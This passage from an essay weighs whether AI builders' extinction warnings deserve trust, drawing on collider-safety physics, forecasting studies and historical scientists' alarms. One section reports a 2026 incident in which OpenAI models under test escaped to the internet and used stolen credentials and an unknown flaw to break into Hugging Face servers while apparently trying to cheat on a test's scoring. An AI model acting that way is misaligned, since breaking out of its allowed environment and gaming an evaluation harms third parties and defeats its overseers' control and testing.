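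Bengio describes a slower change. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book and understood its argument about losing control of machines, but he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed, and more so after GPT-4. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. His concern grew over the winter and spring of 2023, and he signed the March letter that asked for a pause. In early May, AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* still reported that he and LeCun did "not quite agree" with Hinton. By the end of May, Bengio had signed the statement on extinction.

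Bengio had reasons to resist the conclusion that AI could be catastrophic. It made him question the value of his life's work, and he writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He accepts that biases probably still affect his thinking, but wishful thinking would have led him to dismiss the risks.

Both men changed their minds mainly about how soon machines would match or surpass people. Bengio had known the argument that AI could be dangerous since at least 2019, and the new systems made it seem urgent. So their changes of mind are better evidence that very capable AI may come soon than that it would kill people.

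A different selection effect is still possible, since people may cite these two because they became alarmed. Among hundreds of senior researchers, a few will change their minds about almost anything. It would be fairer to choose a group for some other reason and see how its members' views changed. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award are such a group, though a tiny one. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed about extinction, while LeCun saw the same systems and did not.

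It is hard to name a researcher of Hinton's standing who has publicly gone from fearing extinction to dismissing it. Altman's comments grew calmer after he signed the May 2023 statement on extinction, but he is an executive with a product to sell. LeCun and Ng don't count either, because they never shared the fear. Such researchers may well exist, but one who quietly stopped worrying would have drawn much less attention than Hinton did when he started.

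## Are the people who build AI experts on whether it will cause catastrophe?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun understand neural networks better than almost anyone, but they disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. Knowing how to build the technology is evidently not enough to settle the question. The physicists who assessed the colliders were in a better position because they could use much of their knowledge of physics to judge the danger.

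### What nature had already tested

Whether a collider can destroy the Earth depends on what its collisions produce and how those products affect ordinary matter. Particle physicists study such collisions for a living, and astronomers can see what similar collisions have done to planets and stars.

The similar collisions come from cosmic rays, fast particles that reach the Earth from space. CERN designed the LHC to give each proton an energy of 7 trillion electronvolts and to smash pairs of protons together head-on. A cosmic ray needs much more energy than that to cause an equally violent collision, because it hits a particle that is standing still, and most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The threshold is about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. Cosmic rays above it arrive at a measured rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per square centimetre per second. Ellis and colleagues multiplied this rate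 by the Earth's surface area and by its age in seconds:

(5 × 10⁻¹⁴) × (5 × 10¹⁸) × (1.4 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.5 × 10²²

CERN expected about 10¹⁷ proton collisions in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over the life of the experiments. Cosmic rays hitting the Earth have already produced the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHCs. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of about a billion LHCs there.

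This argument is enough to answer the fear that a collision might shift empty space into a more stable state. If a collision could do this, the new state would spread outward however fast the colliding particles had been moving, and it would have filled large parts of the visible universe billions of years ago.

### Why the Earth's survival was not enough

Black holes and strangelets are harder to rule out, because the danger depends on whether they stay on Earth. Protons that collide head-on in the LHC have opposite momenta that largely cancel, so a black hole made from them might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep the cosmic ray's forward motion. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) calculated that the heaviest black hole the LHC could make would, if a cosmic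 ray made it instead, have an energy of at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts, about 7,000 times the energy contained in its own mass.

Such a black hole would cross the Earth in a fraction of a second and probably hit very little on the way. Johnson imagines an atom enlarged to two miles wide. A large nucleus would be the size of a basketball, and the black hole would be far smaller. It could grow only by directly hitting a quark, an electron or another elementary particle. So the Earth could have survived any number of black holes that passed through it and still be in danger from one that stayed inside.

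The physicists also couldn't find out whether the machine was safe by switching it on and watching what happened. A trapped black hole would grow slowly at first, for the same reason that a fast one would do little damage. Otto Rössler calculated that the world might end a little over five years after the LHC's first collisions at full energy. His physics was wrong, but if he had been right, a lack of harm on the first day wouldn't have shown that the machine was safe.

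### How dense stars closed the gap

Giddings and Mangano began by noting that quarks are electrically charged, so most black holes made from colliding quarks would be charged too, at least initially. Ordinary matter slows charged objects so much that even a very fast one would stop inside the Earth or the Sun. If the LHC could make stable charged black holes, cosmic rays would have left billions of them in both bodies by now, and neither has been harmed.

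That left uncharged black holes. A black hole could lose its charge by creating pairs of particles at its edge, but this process relies on nearly the same quantum principles as the radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted would make black holes evaporate. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to be able to lose its charge but unable to evaporate, and nobody had a consistent theory in which both were true.

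Giddings and Mangano assumed it might happen anyway and looked for something dense enough to stop a fast, neutral black hole. They chose white dwarfs, the compact remains of stars like the Sun, and neutron stars, which are even denser. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would lose its speed inside such a star and eventually destroy it by swallowing it.

How quickly this would happen depends on the hidden dimensions that would let the LHC make black holes in the first place. They would make gravity unusually strong at short distances, while beyond some crossover distance it would follow the familiar law. Giddings and Mangano considered two cases:

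- If the crossover distance is less than about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole trapped in the Earth would need longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system to grow to a significant size.
- If it is more than 200 ångströms, the Earth might not have that long. But then dense stars would not last either, and astronomers can see some that are at least a billion years old. Their survival rules out stable black holes for any crossover distance above about 15 ångströms.

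The stars cover the whole dangerous range with a wide margin. The physicists also made the LHC look as dangerous as possible by assuming that black holes would grow at the fastest possible rate in the Earth and the slowest possible rate in a star. They checked whether the stars' strong magnetic fields would keep cosmic rays away from the surface. For neutron stars, they considered pairs in which cosmic rays hit a companion star instead, making neutral black holes that could pass through the magnetic field and into the neutron star.

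Strangelets posed a similar problem, because a fast one might break up inside the Moon before it could do any damage. Arnon Dar and his colleagues at CERN had avoided this problem in their 1999 study of RHIC by considering collisions in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any resulting strangelets, and newly forming stars would absorb them. Those stars would then explode, so astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do.

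By 2008 Ellis and colleagues also had measurements from RHIC, where collisions reached about 1.6 trillion degrees. They compared the chance of a strangelet forming in such heat to that of making an ice cube in a furnace. They added that a first test of the theory behind this comparison would need only about a thousand collisions between heavy nuclei at the LHC.

Almost every step in the arguments for collider safety used something physicists had measured or could limit with a worst-case assumption. Giddings and Mangano also needed data from astronomy, but they could put the ages of white dwarfs directly into their equations. Because they published each step, Rainer Plaga could point to the one he rejected. Whether the disaster could happen was a question for physics, but how much risk would be acceptable was not, as Adrian Kent had objected about RHIC.

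### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even experts on the right subject make mistakes. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg showed how much this matters when experts estimate a very small probability. All three worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival.

Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens, and let *A* mean that the experts' argument for safety is sound. A safety report can only give the probability of *X* on the assumption that *A* is true. The probability that people actually care about is:

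P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, and the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. Suppose too that, if it is wrong, catastrophe is still unlikely, at one in a thousand. Then:

P(*X*) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The result is one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the report, so the total would hardly change if the report's figure were one in a trillion. A report that rules out the catastrophe entirely has the same problem, because its conclusion depends on its argument being sound.

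One in a thousand may sound harsh on careful scientists, but Ord and colleagues had reasons to think it generous. A statistical study of biomedical journals had estimated that, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would have to be retracted. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of the drugs they give. Dar's argument about strangelets took around 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be:

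1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

The safety case for RHIC also had a flaw. In 2005, five years after the machine started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this and confirmed the original conclusion, putting the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion a year, below the limit of two in a billion that Dar's group had given.

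That episode shows why P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. A machine can be safe even if the proof of its safety contains a mistake. Ord and colleagues admitted that they had very little idea what value to use for the LHC, so they calculated how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the value would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume a figure that low without an argument for it, and that CERN needed such an argument before it could rely on its latest safety report.

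This was a reasonable request, but the formula can easily sound more alarming than it is. Someone who knew nothing about the LHC except that a proof of its safety contained an error would still have good reason to expect it to be harmless. Critics would need a further reason to think the error hid a real danger.

Independent arguments also reduce the problem. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for offering three: black holes should evaporate; if they don't, they probably can't lose their charge; and if they can, the dense stars show that they grow too slowly to matter. If each argument independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, all three would fail together only one time in a billion. These arguments were not fully independent, since the same two people assembled them, but one connection between them makes danger less likely. If physicists are wrong about evaporation,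 they are probably also wrong about how black holes lose their charge, and charged black holes would have stopped inside the Earth long ago.

### Knowing the machine and knowing the world

A similar safety case for AI would have to cover much more than computer science. For AI to cause human extinction, developers would have to build systems far more capable than today's. Those systems would have to act against people's interests and have some means of killing nearly everyone, and people would have to fail to stop them in time. AI researchers know about the systems' capabilities and behaviour. The means of killing is a subject for people who study viruses, weapons or power grids, and whether anyone could stop the systems depends on armies, companies and governments.

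Philip Ball thinks the builders' training makes their judgment worse. According to the summary above his September 2026 article, working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". Ball gives examples of builders speaking outside their field. He writes that Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness dismay cognitive scientists, and that drug developers feel much the same when Demis Hassabis forecasts that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. When CNN asked Jacob Coxon how AI might cause extinction, Coxon pointed to the recent hacking by OpenAI's models. Ball objected that he could have made up that story himself, with no inside knowledge.

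The history of AI gives him some support. In his Prospect essay, he recalls that some of the researchers who founded the field in the 1950s expected machines to have human-like powers of thought within a couple of decades. They were wrong, even though their own subject is where their predictions should have been most reliable.

Hinton made a different kind of mistake in his best-known failed forecast, when he said in 2016 that nobody should train any more radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because AI would soon replace them. *Fool's Expertise* (2026), a post on the technology blog The Observation Deck, attributes the error to his never having asked what a radiologist does. Radiologists do much more than read images, so a machine that reads images well does not replace them. Hinton's expertise in neural networks did not extend to how hospitals work. Forecasting extinction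 also requires predicting what will happen in the world from what a machine can do, in circumstances much less familiar than a hospital.

Still, one famous mistake is a poor measure of Hinton's judgment, and he has also underestimated AI. In 2015 he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, a view he later gave up. His record suggests that people who build AI are unreliable about its effects and timing, but not that they always exaggerate.

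Gary Marcus makes a more careful argument than Ball, because he separates what insiders know from what they don't. Marcus accepts that Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, could testify to how people there think. He sees less reason to trust such people on "how the world works" outside their technical field. His main example is war. People who fear AI imagine, openly or not, a war between humans and machines, and he thinks they know nothing about how wars work. A writer at Talking Points Memo agreed that most of them know very little about the areas from which they expect extinction to come.

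This is the strongest objection to relying on AI researchers, but it does not show that their conclusion is wrong. Marcus is a cognitive scientist, so he is also outside his field when he says confidently that machines could not wipe out humanity. People with the relevant knowledge have done some research on the question. Michael Vermeer's team at RAND, for instance, examined possible routes to extinction and could not rule them out. A virologist who considers only today's tools may also underestimate what a much more capable machine could do with them, and virologists have no special knowledge of how capable machines will become. Giddings and Mangano could put an astronomer's figure for a star's age into an equation, but nobody knows how to combine a virologist's judgment with a computer scientist's in that way.

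### What the Hugging Face attack showed

The best reply to Ball and Marcus is that people at AI companies can test systems that nobody else can use, and can see those systems fail. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models exploit weaknesses in software. It had relaxed their usual safeguards because the test was supposed to run in an isolated environment. According to KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, the models got onto the internet and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed them to do this. One of the models had only just been released, and the other, which OpenAI called even more capable, was still being tested internally.

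OpenAI said the models were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on a test. METR, a research group that investigated the attack with OpenAI's cooperation, concluded in August that the models seemed to be trying more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told KTVU that he had never seen a language model act so autonomously in a cyber operation. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers consider the attack the first real case of the loss of control that researchers have long worried about, although the immediate damage was limited.

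Other experts thought OpenAI was blaming its software for its own carelessness. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that people had decided to switch off the safeguards. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball quotes, added that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally left the models a route to the internet and could have shut them down at any time if they had been paying attention. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the system had done what it was asked to do and cheated, rather than gone rogue.

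In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus took some comfort that the models had not invented a goal of their own and were trying to cheat on a test, not take over the world. But he called the attack a wake-up call, because the safeguards OpenAI had switched off are probably unreliable too, and he expected more incidents like it.

The attack is good evidence that a machine can cause harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, in this case doing well on a test, and that the engineers in charge may not expect it. The critics are right that the models had no wish to harm anyone, but Stuart Russell's argument depends only on a machine having an ordinary goal.

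The attack is much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to break into computers, and they broke into one company's. They did not need the knowledge of biology or warfare that Marcus has in mind. The attack also did not show whether a machine would resist being switched off, since by Mitchell's account nobody tried to switch the models off until it was too late.

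The attack also gives mixed evidence about how much more insiders know than outsiders. Nobody outside OpenAI could have tested the unreleased model, but Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its own models were responsible. By September, when Coxon used the attack to explain his fears on television, anyone could read about it. Insiders may know of worse failures that no company has disclosed, but a listener can't give much weight to evidence that nobody will describe. METR's investigation suggests a way around this, because its staff needed only access, not jobs at OpenAI, to examine what had happened.

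### Experts against forecasters

If neither builders nor their critics have all the relevant knowledge, it might be better to ask people who are good at forecasting in general. *Superforecasters* are people with exceptionally good records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Ezra Karger and his colleagues brought them together with experts in 2022 for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which people estimated various threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. As The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* put it, the superforecasters were more optimistic than the AI experts. Their median answers about AI were:

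| Event before 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups argued for months, with prizes for being persuasive, but their estimates barely converged.

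Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that could be settled within a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. That weakens the conclusion a sceptic could draw, that people who forecast well are less afraid of AI than people who build it. The tournament's questions about nearer events are a fairer test.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had organised the tournament, checked the forecasts that could be assessed by then. Overall, neither group had been significantly more accurate. Both had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. That July, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes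 an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

In 2026 the institute reported that the median expert it surveyed was still substantially underestimating AI progress, judging by recent test results.

These results count against Ball's claim. If working on AI made people less reliable about it, the experts should have done worse than the superforecasters on questions about AI, but they did better. They also erred in the opposite direction from the pioneers of the 1950s, because they expected too little of AI. But their advantage was in predicting what AI would be able to do, where builders should be expected to have one. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and how much danger they saw in the long term, so the experts' better predictions about mathematics tests are not a reason to trust their 3% estimate more.

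The missed forecasts can also support either side. Someone who felt safe because they expected superintelligence to be many decades away should feel less safe now that progress has been faster than almost everyone predicted. A sceptic can point out that machines have gained these abilities early without causing human extinction, though the people who fear extinction mostly expect it from machines more capable than any that exist.

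More predictions with dates would help people judge how well AI developers can forecast catastrophe. In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. People will know by the autumn of 2027 whether it happened. He described it only as a possibility, so one year without a takeover would not prove him wrong, but a series of such warnings would eventually provide a track record.

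### Two sides without a calculation

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* criticises Amodei's warning and others like it. It points out that the severity of an outcome is little guide to its likelihood. It says AI builders have a particular duty to supply evidence, because most people cannot test the most advanced systems and must trust the companies that build them. The article contrasts these builders with the physicists of the 1940s, who calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere before anyone tested one.

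AI researchers could supply more evidence than they do. Ball complains that nobody seems curious about how Evan Hubinger arrived at his figure of over 10%. But researchers, including LeCun, cannot do the kind of calculation the physicists did, because they have no equations for how a superintelligent machine would behave or how governments would respond to it.

The formula from Ord and colleagues shows what this does to both sides. For colliders, the chance that the safety argument was wrong might have been one in a thousand. For AI it is much larger, whichever argument one picks. Suppose someone accepts LeCun's view that language models are a dead end, and thinks that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million if he is right. She gives him an 80% chance of being right, and puts the danger at 5% if he is wrong:

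(0.000001 × 0.8) + (0.05 × 0.2) ≈ 1%

The one-in-a-million figure contributes almost nothing to the answer. She ends up at 1%, ten thousand times that figure, because she isn't sure that LeCun is right.

The same thing happens to near-certain doom. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI built with current techniques would almost certainly kill everyone. Suppose a listener puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% if his argument is sound and at 1% if it isn't. If she gives the argument a 20% chance of being sound, her answer is:

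(0.99 × 0.2) + (0.01 × 0.8) ≈ 21%

If she gives it only a 5% chance, the answer falls to about 6%. All these inputs are invented, but they show that most of the difference between 21% and 6%, or between either figure and 1%, comes from how much someone trusts a chain of reasoning that nobody can check by calculation.

AI researchers' expertise helps with parts of that reasoning. Someone who has trained large models is better placed than a novelist or a physicist to judge whether LeCun is right about language models, and the forecasting results suggest that such people know more than others about how fast AI is improving. Their expertise helps much less with the rest, so Hinton's 10–20% deserves less trust than a physicist's estimate of how quickly a black hole would grow. LeCun's "zero concerns" deserves no more trust than Hinton's estimate, because he has no evidence comparable to the survival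 of white dwarfs. Hermann Nicolai could show Rössler exactly where his physics went wrong, but neither Hinton nor LeCun has been able to show the other such an error.

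## How have scientists' alarms about their own work turned out?

Scientists in other fields have warned about their own work before, and in some cases the outcome is known. If an insider's alarm is good evidence of danger, those earlier insiders should often have been right. In four well-known cases, two alarms proved unfounded or overstated and two proved sound.

### Would an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

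In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, suggested that the explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to react with each other. If those reactions heated the surrounding air enough to continue there, they would spread around the planet and kill everyone. Some of his colleagues were sceptical and others were frightened. Hans Bethe, who became the project's head of theory, dismissed the idea at once, but he and Emil Konopinski still did the calculations, as Homeland Security Newswire recounts.

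The fire could spread only if the reactions released energy faster than the hot air lost it. Hot air loses energy because its electrons give off radiation, most of which escapes. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a report that Los Alamos National Laboratory later made public. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the most dangerous assumption. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they met, which made a reaction about 16 times as likely as the highest likelihood anyone had measured for neutrons hitting nitrogen. Even so, the air lost energy faster than the reactions released it at every temperature. The margin became thin at extreme temperatures, but according to the summary reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could reach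 those temperatures.

Manhattan Project scientists disagreed about how small the risk of igniting the atmosphere had seemed. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had run the project's Metallurgical Laboratory. By her account, he would have stopped work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe replied in 1976 that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". AI Impacts thinks Compton probably did set that limit, since he never disputed Buck's article in the three years before he died.

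Bethe is probably right that nobody calculated odds of three in a million, because the report compares energy gained with energy lost and gives no odds. But he had been less certain about ignition soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. The report dates from 1946, after the first bombs had exploded, and its three authors still wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

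If Compton did set the limit, it was strict. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths, and he was prepared to keep to it even though he feared Nazi Germany might win the war. The median AI researcher's estimate of 10% in the latest large survey is more than 30,000 times higher than that limit.

The physicists tested their bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, in the Trinity test, and it did not ignite the atmosphere. The public learned only years later that they had considered whether it might.

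### Should biologists have paused their experiments?

In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They planned to put the combination, known as recombinant DNA, into living bacteria. Another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns, and Berg dropped the experiment after talking to colleagues who feared that the bacteria might escape. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) describes how the worry became public. In 1973 biologists at a conference learned of a much easier method that could join DNA from any two organisms, and they voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee, which in July 1974 asked biologists to stop certain experiments voluntarily.

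Biologists disagreed about whether the pause was necessary. One worried that gut bacteria with a gene for digesting cellulose would deprive people of dietary fibre and cause bowel disease. Bernard Davis of Harvard answered that bacteria must already be swapping DNA in nature. He argued that if the new combinations had any advantage, they would already be common, so any that escaped should die out. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the call for a pause but soon changed his mind. Everyone obeyed the pause, including those who thought it pointless.

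In February 1975 scientists met lawyers, officials and journalists at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to end the pause and adopt safety rules, which banned a few experiments. Watson, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers' statement.

The diseases feared from recombinant DNA never appeared. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counted hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and accepted that the people who had seen no risk were right. In 2007 he said the scientists had "overestimated the risks" but had been sensible to be cautious when they had no data. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* quotes him already telling a television interviewer in 1977, while the controversy was still going on, that speaking out had been "the right thing to do".

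His defence is reasonable, because a small chance of a terrible epidemic can justify a short pause. Berg later recalled that the committee's members privately thought there was probably little or no risk, but that none could say it was zero. They were therefore closer to Adrian Kent, who said only that nobody had shown RHIC to be safe, than to Hinton, who gives a 10–20% chance of extinction. But Davis's argument was available at the time, and Grace found that experts still disagree about whether the biologists should have known better.

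The biologists' caution was partly self-interested, although Berg believed the public trusted them because they had raised the alarm against their own interests. Grace found that many of them feared the government would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. Lawyers at Asilomar also warned them that they could be liable for any harm, and Berg thought this warning changed the outcome considerably.

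### Leo Szilard and the atomic bomb

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who hoped to get power from splitting atoms was "talking moonshine". He had a good reason. According to an UnHerd essay on AI, physicists were splitting lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and so few protons hit that the experiment used far more energy than it released.

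The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard found a way round the problem with Rutherford's method almost immediately. If splitting one nucleus released particles that split others, the process would keep itself going. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, notes that Szilard had the idea five years before anyone discovered fission, the kind of splitting that makes such a chain reaction possible, and twelve years before the first atomic bombs. A listener who relied on credentials would have believed Rutherford, who was right about his own method but wrong to assume that there would be no other.

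Szilard tried several ways to control the danger. Katja Grace studied them for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New report* (2015) gives her conclusions. In 1934 he took out a secret patent on the chain reaction, perhaps to hide the idea or to interest the military, but it did neither. He had more success persuading physicists to withhold sensitive results, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Several countries then started weapons programmes.

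In August 1939 Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a German bomb. Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee on uranium. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits the letter with eventually leading to the American bomb project, but Grace found little sign that it was why the work later sped up.

Szilard was right that a chain reaction was possible and that it could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any before it. His most urgent fear, that Germany would build one first, was exaggerated, since the German project fell far behind for reasons that had little to do with him. In 1945 he opposed using the bomb on Japan and predicted the arms race that followed with the Soviet Union, according to Physics Today. Glaser (2025) notes in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* that the world's stock of nuclear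 weapons is growing again for the first time since the Cold War ended. But Szilard also popularised the cobalt bomb, an unrealistic route to human extinction, so even his record is mixed.

The UnHerd essay compares Hinton and Bengio with the physicists who took atomic energy seriously, and LeCun with Rutherford. It concludes that a layperson in 1933 should have been uncertain and therefore a little scared. That conclusion is fair, but the comparison depends on choosing 1933. A layperson who heard Teller and Bethe disagree in 1942 about whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere should have been uncertain too, and that fear turned out to be unfounded.

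### Alexander Fleming and resistant bacteria

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about its misuse at the end of his 1945 Nobel lecture. Once anyone could buy the drug in a shop, he said, people might take too little of it, and the bacteria that survived would become resistant.

*Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023) shows that Fleming's colleagues largely agreed with him. Researchers had seen resistant infections as early as 1942, during the first trials, and had produced resistance in the laboratory. When the British government consulted Fleming and three other experts in 1947, all four advised against unrestricted sale. Scientists were less sure how bad the problem would become. In 1948 the bacteriologist Amalia Voureka found that resistant bacteria could become vulnerable again, and she doubted that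 every strain of *Staphylococcus* would soon be resistant.

In 1947 the British Parliament restricted the sale of penicillin, and by 1953 Americans needed a prescription for antibiotics. But in 1949 researchers discovered by accident that antibiotics made farm animals grow faster. The United States licensed them for animal feed in 1951, and Britain did the same in 1953, although members of Parliament knew about resistance. A British government inquiry did not recommend a partial ban until 1969.

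By then more than 80% of infections with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of hospital infections, were resistant to penicillin. Resistant bacteria now contribute to more than 35,000 deaths a year in the United States. AMR Insights' *The Fleming Initiative and Google DeepMind lay the path for AI* (2025) gives a forecast of nearly 40 million deaths worldwide by 2050.

Fleming was right about the danger of penicillin resistance, though he blamed careless patients and did not foresee the use of antibiotics on farms. His prediction was much easier to make than one about superintelligence, because he could watch bacteria become resistant in a dish and natural selection explained why they did. The problem then grew over decades, which gave governments time to correct some of their mistakes.

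### Did being an insider make the difference?

Sceptics can make a good argument from these cases, because neither of the well-founded alarms was about human extinction. The only alarm that clearly was, that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, was unfounded. But one case is weak evidence, and the physicists of 1942 could settle their question by calculation, while AI researchers cannot yet settle theirs that way.

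The cases better support a different claim, that people investigate alarms raised by insiders but usually just rebut those raised by outsiders. Teller's question led to a calculation, Berg's worry to a pause and a conference, and Fleming's warning to a law. Walter Wagner's letter about RHIC got a reply in a magazine, and judges dismissed his lawsuits.

There are exceptions on both sides. Outsiders did prompt one investigation. AI Impacts notes that Brookhaven commissioned its safety review because press reports had alarmed the public. And Szilard, an insider, had little success with his early warnings. Still, insiders can act on their concerns more directly. Berg could stop his own experiment and Teller could help with the calculation, whereas Wagner could only ask a court to make physicists stop. An insider's alarm is therefore more likely to lead to evidence, whether or not the insider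 is right.

### The alarms nobody remembers

Nobody drew these four cases at random, so two sound alarms among them do not mean that insiders are right half the time. MIRI chose to study Szilard and Asilomar because people already cited them as successes. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases that seemed similar to AI, including those two. AI Impacts describes its five cases as the few its author could find.

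Fame distorts such a list. If resistant bacteria had never spread, few people would remember the end of Fleming's lecture. Suppose scientists have raised 100 alarms about their own work and only 10 were sound. If historians remember eight of the sound ones and four of the other 90, the share of remembered alarms that were sound is:

8 / (8 + 4) ≈ 67%

The true share is 10%. The error can also go the other way, since a warning that people act on in time may look like a false alarm afterwards. The geneticist George Church told Grace that "lots of people who think ahead get forgotten". Recombinant DNA was probably not such a case, because biologists relaxed most of their rules and the harm still did not appear.

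A fair sample would need a rule for choosing cases that does not depend on how they ended. Researchers could take every warning that scientists in certain fields published in leading journals, or put to safety committees, between two fixed dates, including those that colleagues quickly settled. They would also need to decide beforehand which warnings count as sound, since Szilard was right about the bomb but largely wrong about Germany. Some cases would have no result yet. Since about 2005, for example, scientists who search for extraterrestrial life have argued over whether sending messages into space might attract hostile aliens.

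Even a complete list of alarms would not be enough to give a likelihood ratio, because that also depends on how often insiders stay calm about something dangerous. Imagine that insiders warn about 10 of 20 dangerous technologies and 10 of 200 harmless ones. Half of their alarms are sound, and the likelihood ratio is:

(10/20) / (10/200) = 10

If there were only 20 harmless technologies and insiders still warned about 10 of them, half of their alarms would again be sound, but the ratio would be 1, so the alarms would be worthless as evidence. Researchers would have to count the harmless and dangerous technologies that insiders never warned about to tell these situations apart. To compare insiders with outsiders, they would need the same counts for outsiders' warnings about the same technologies.
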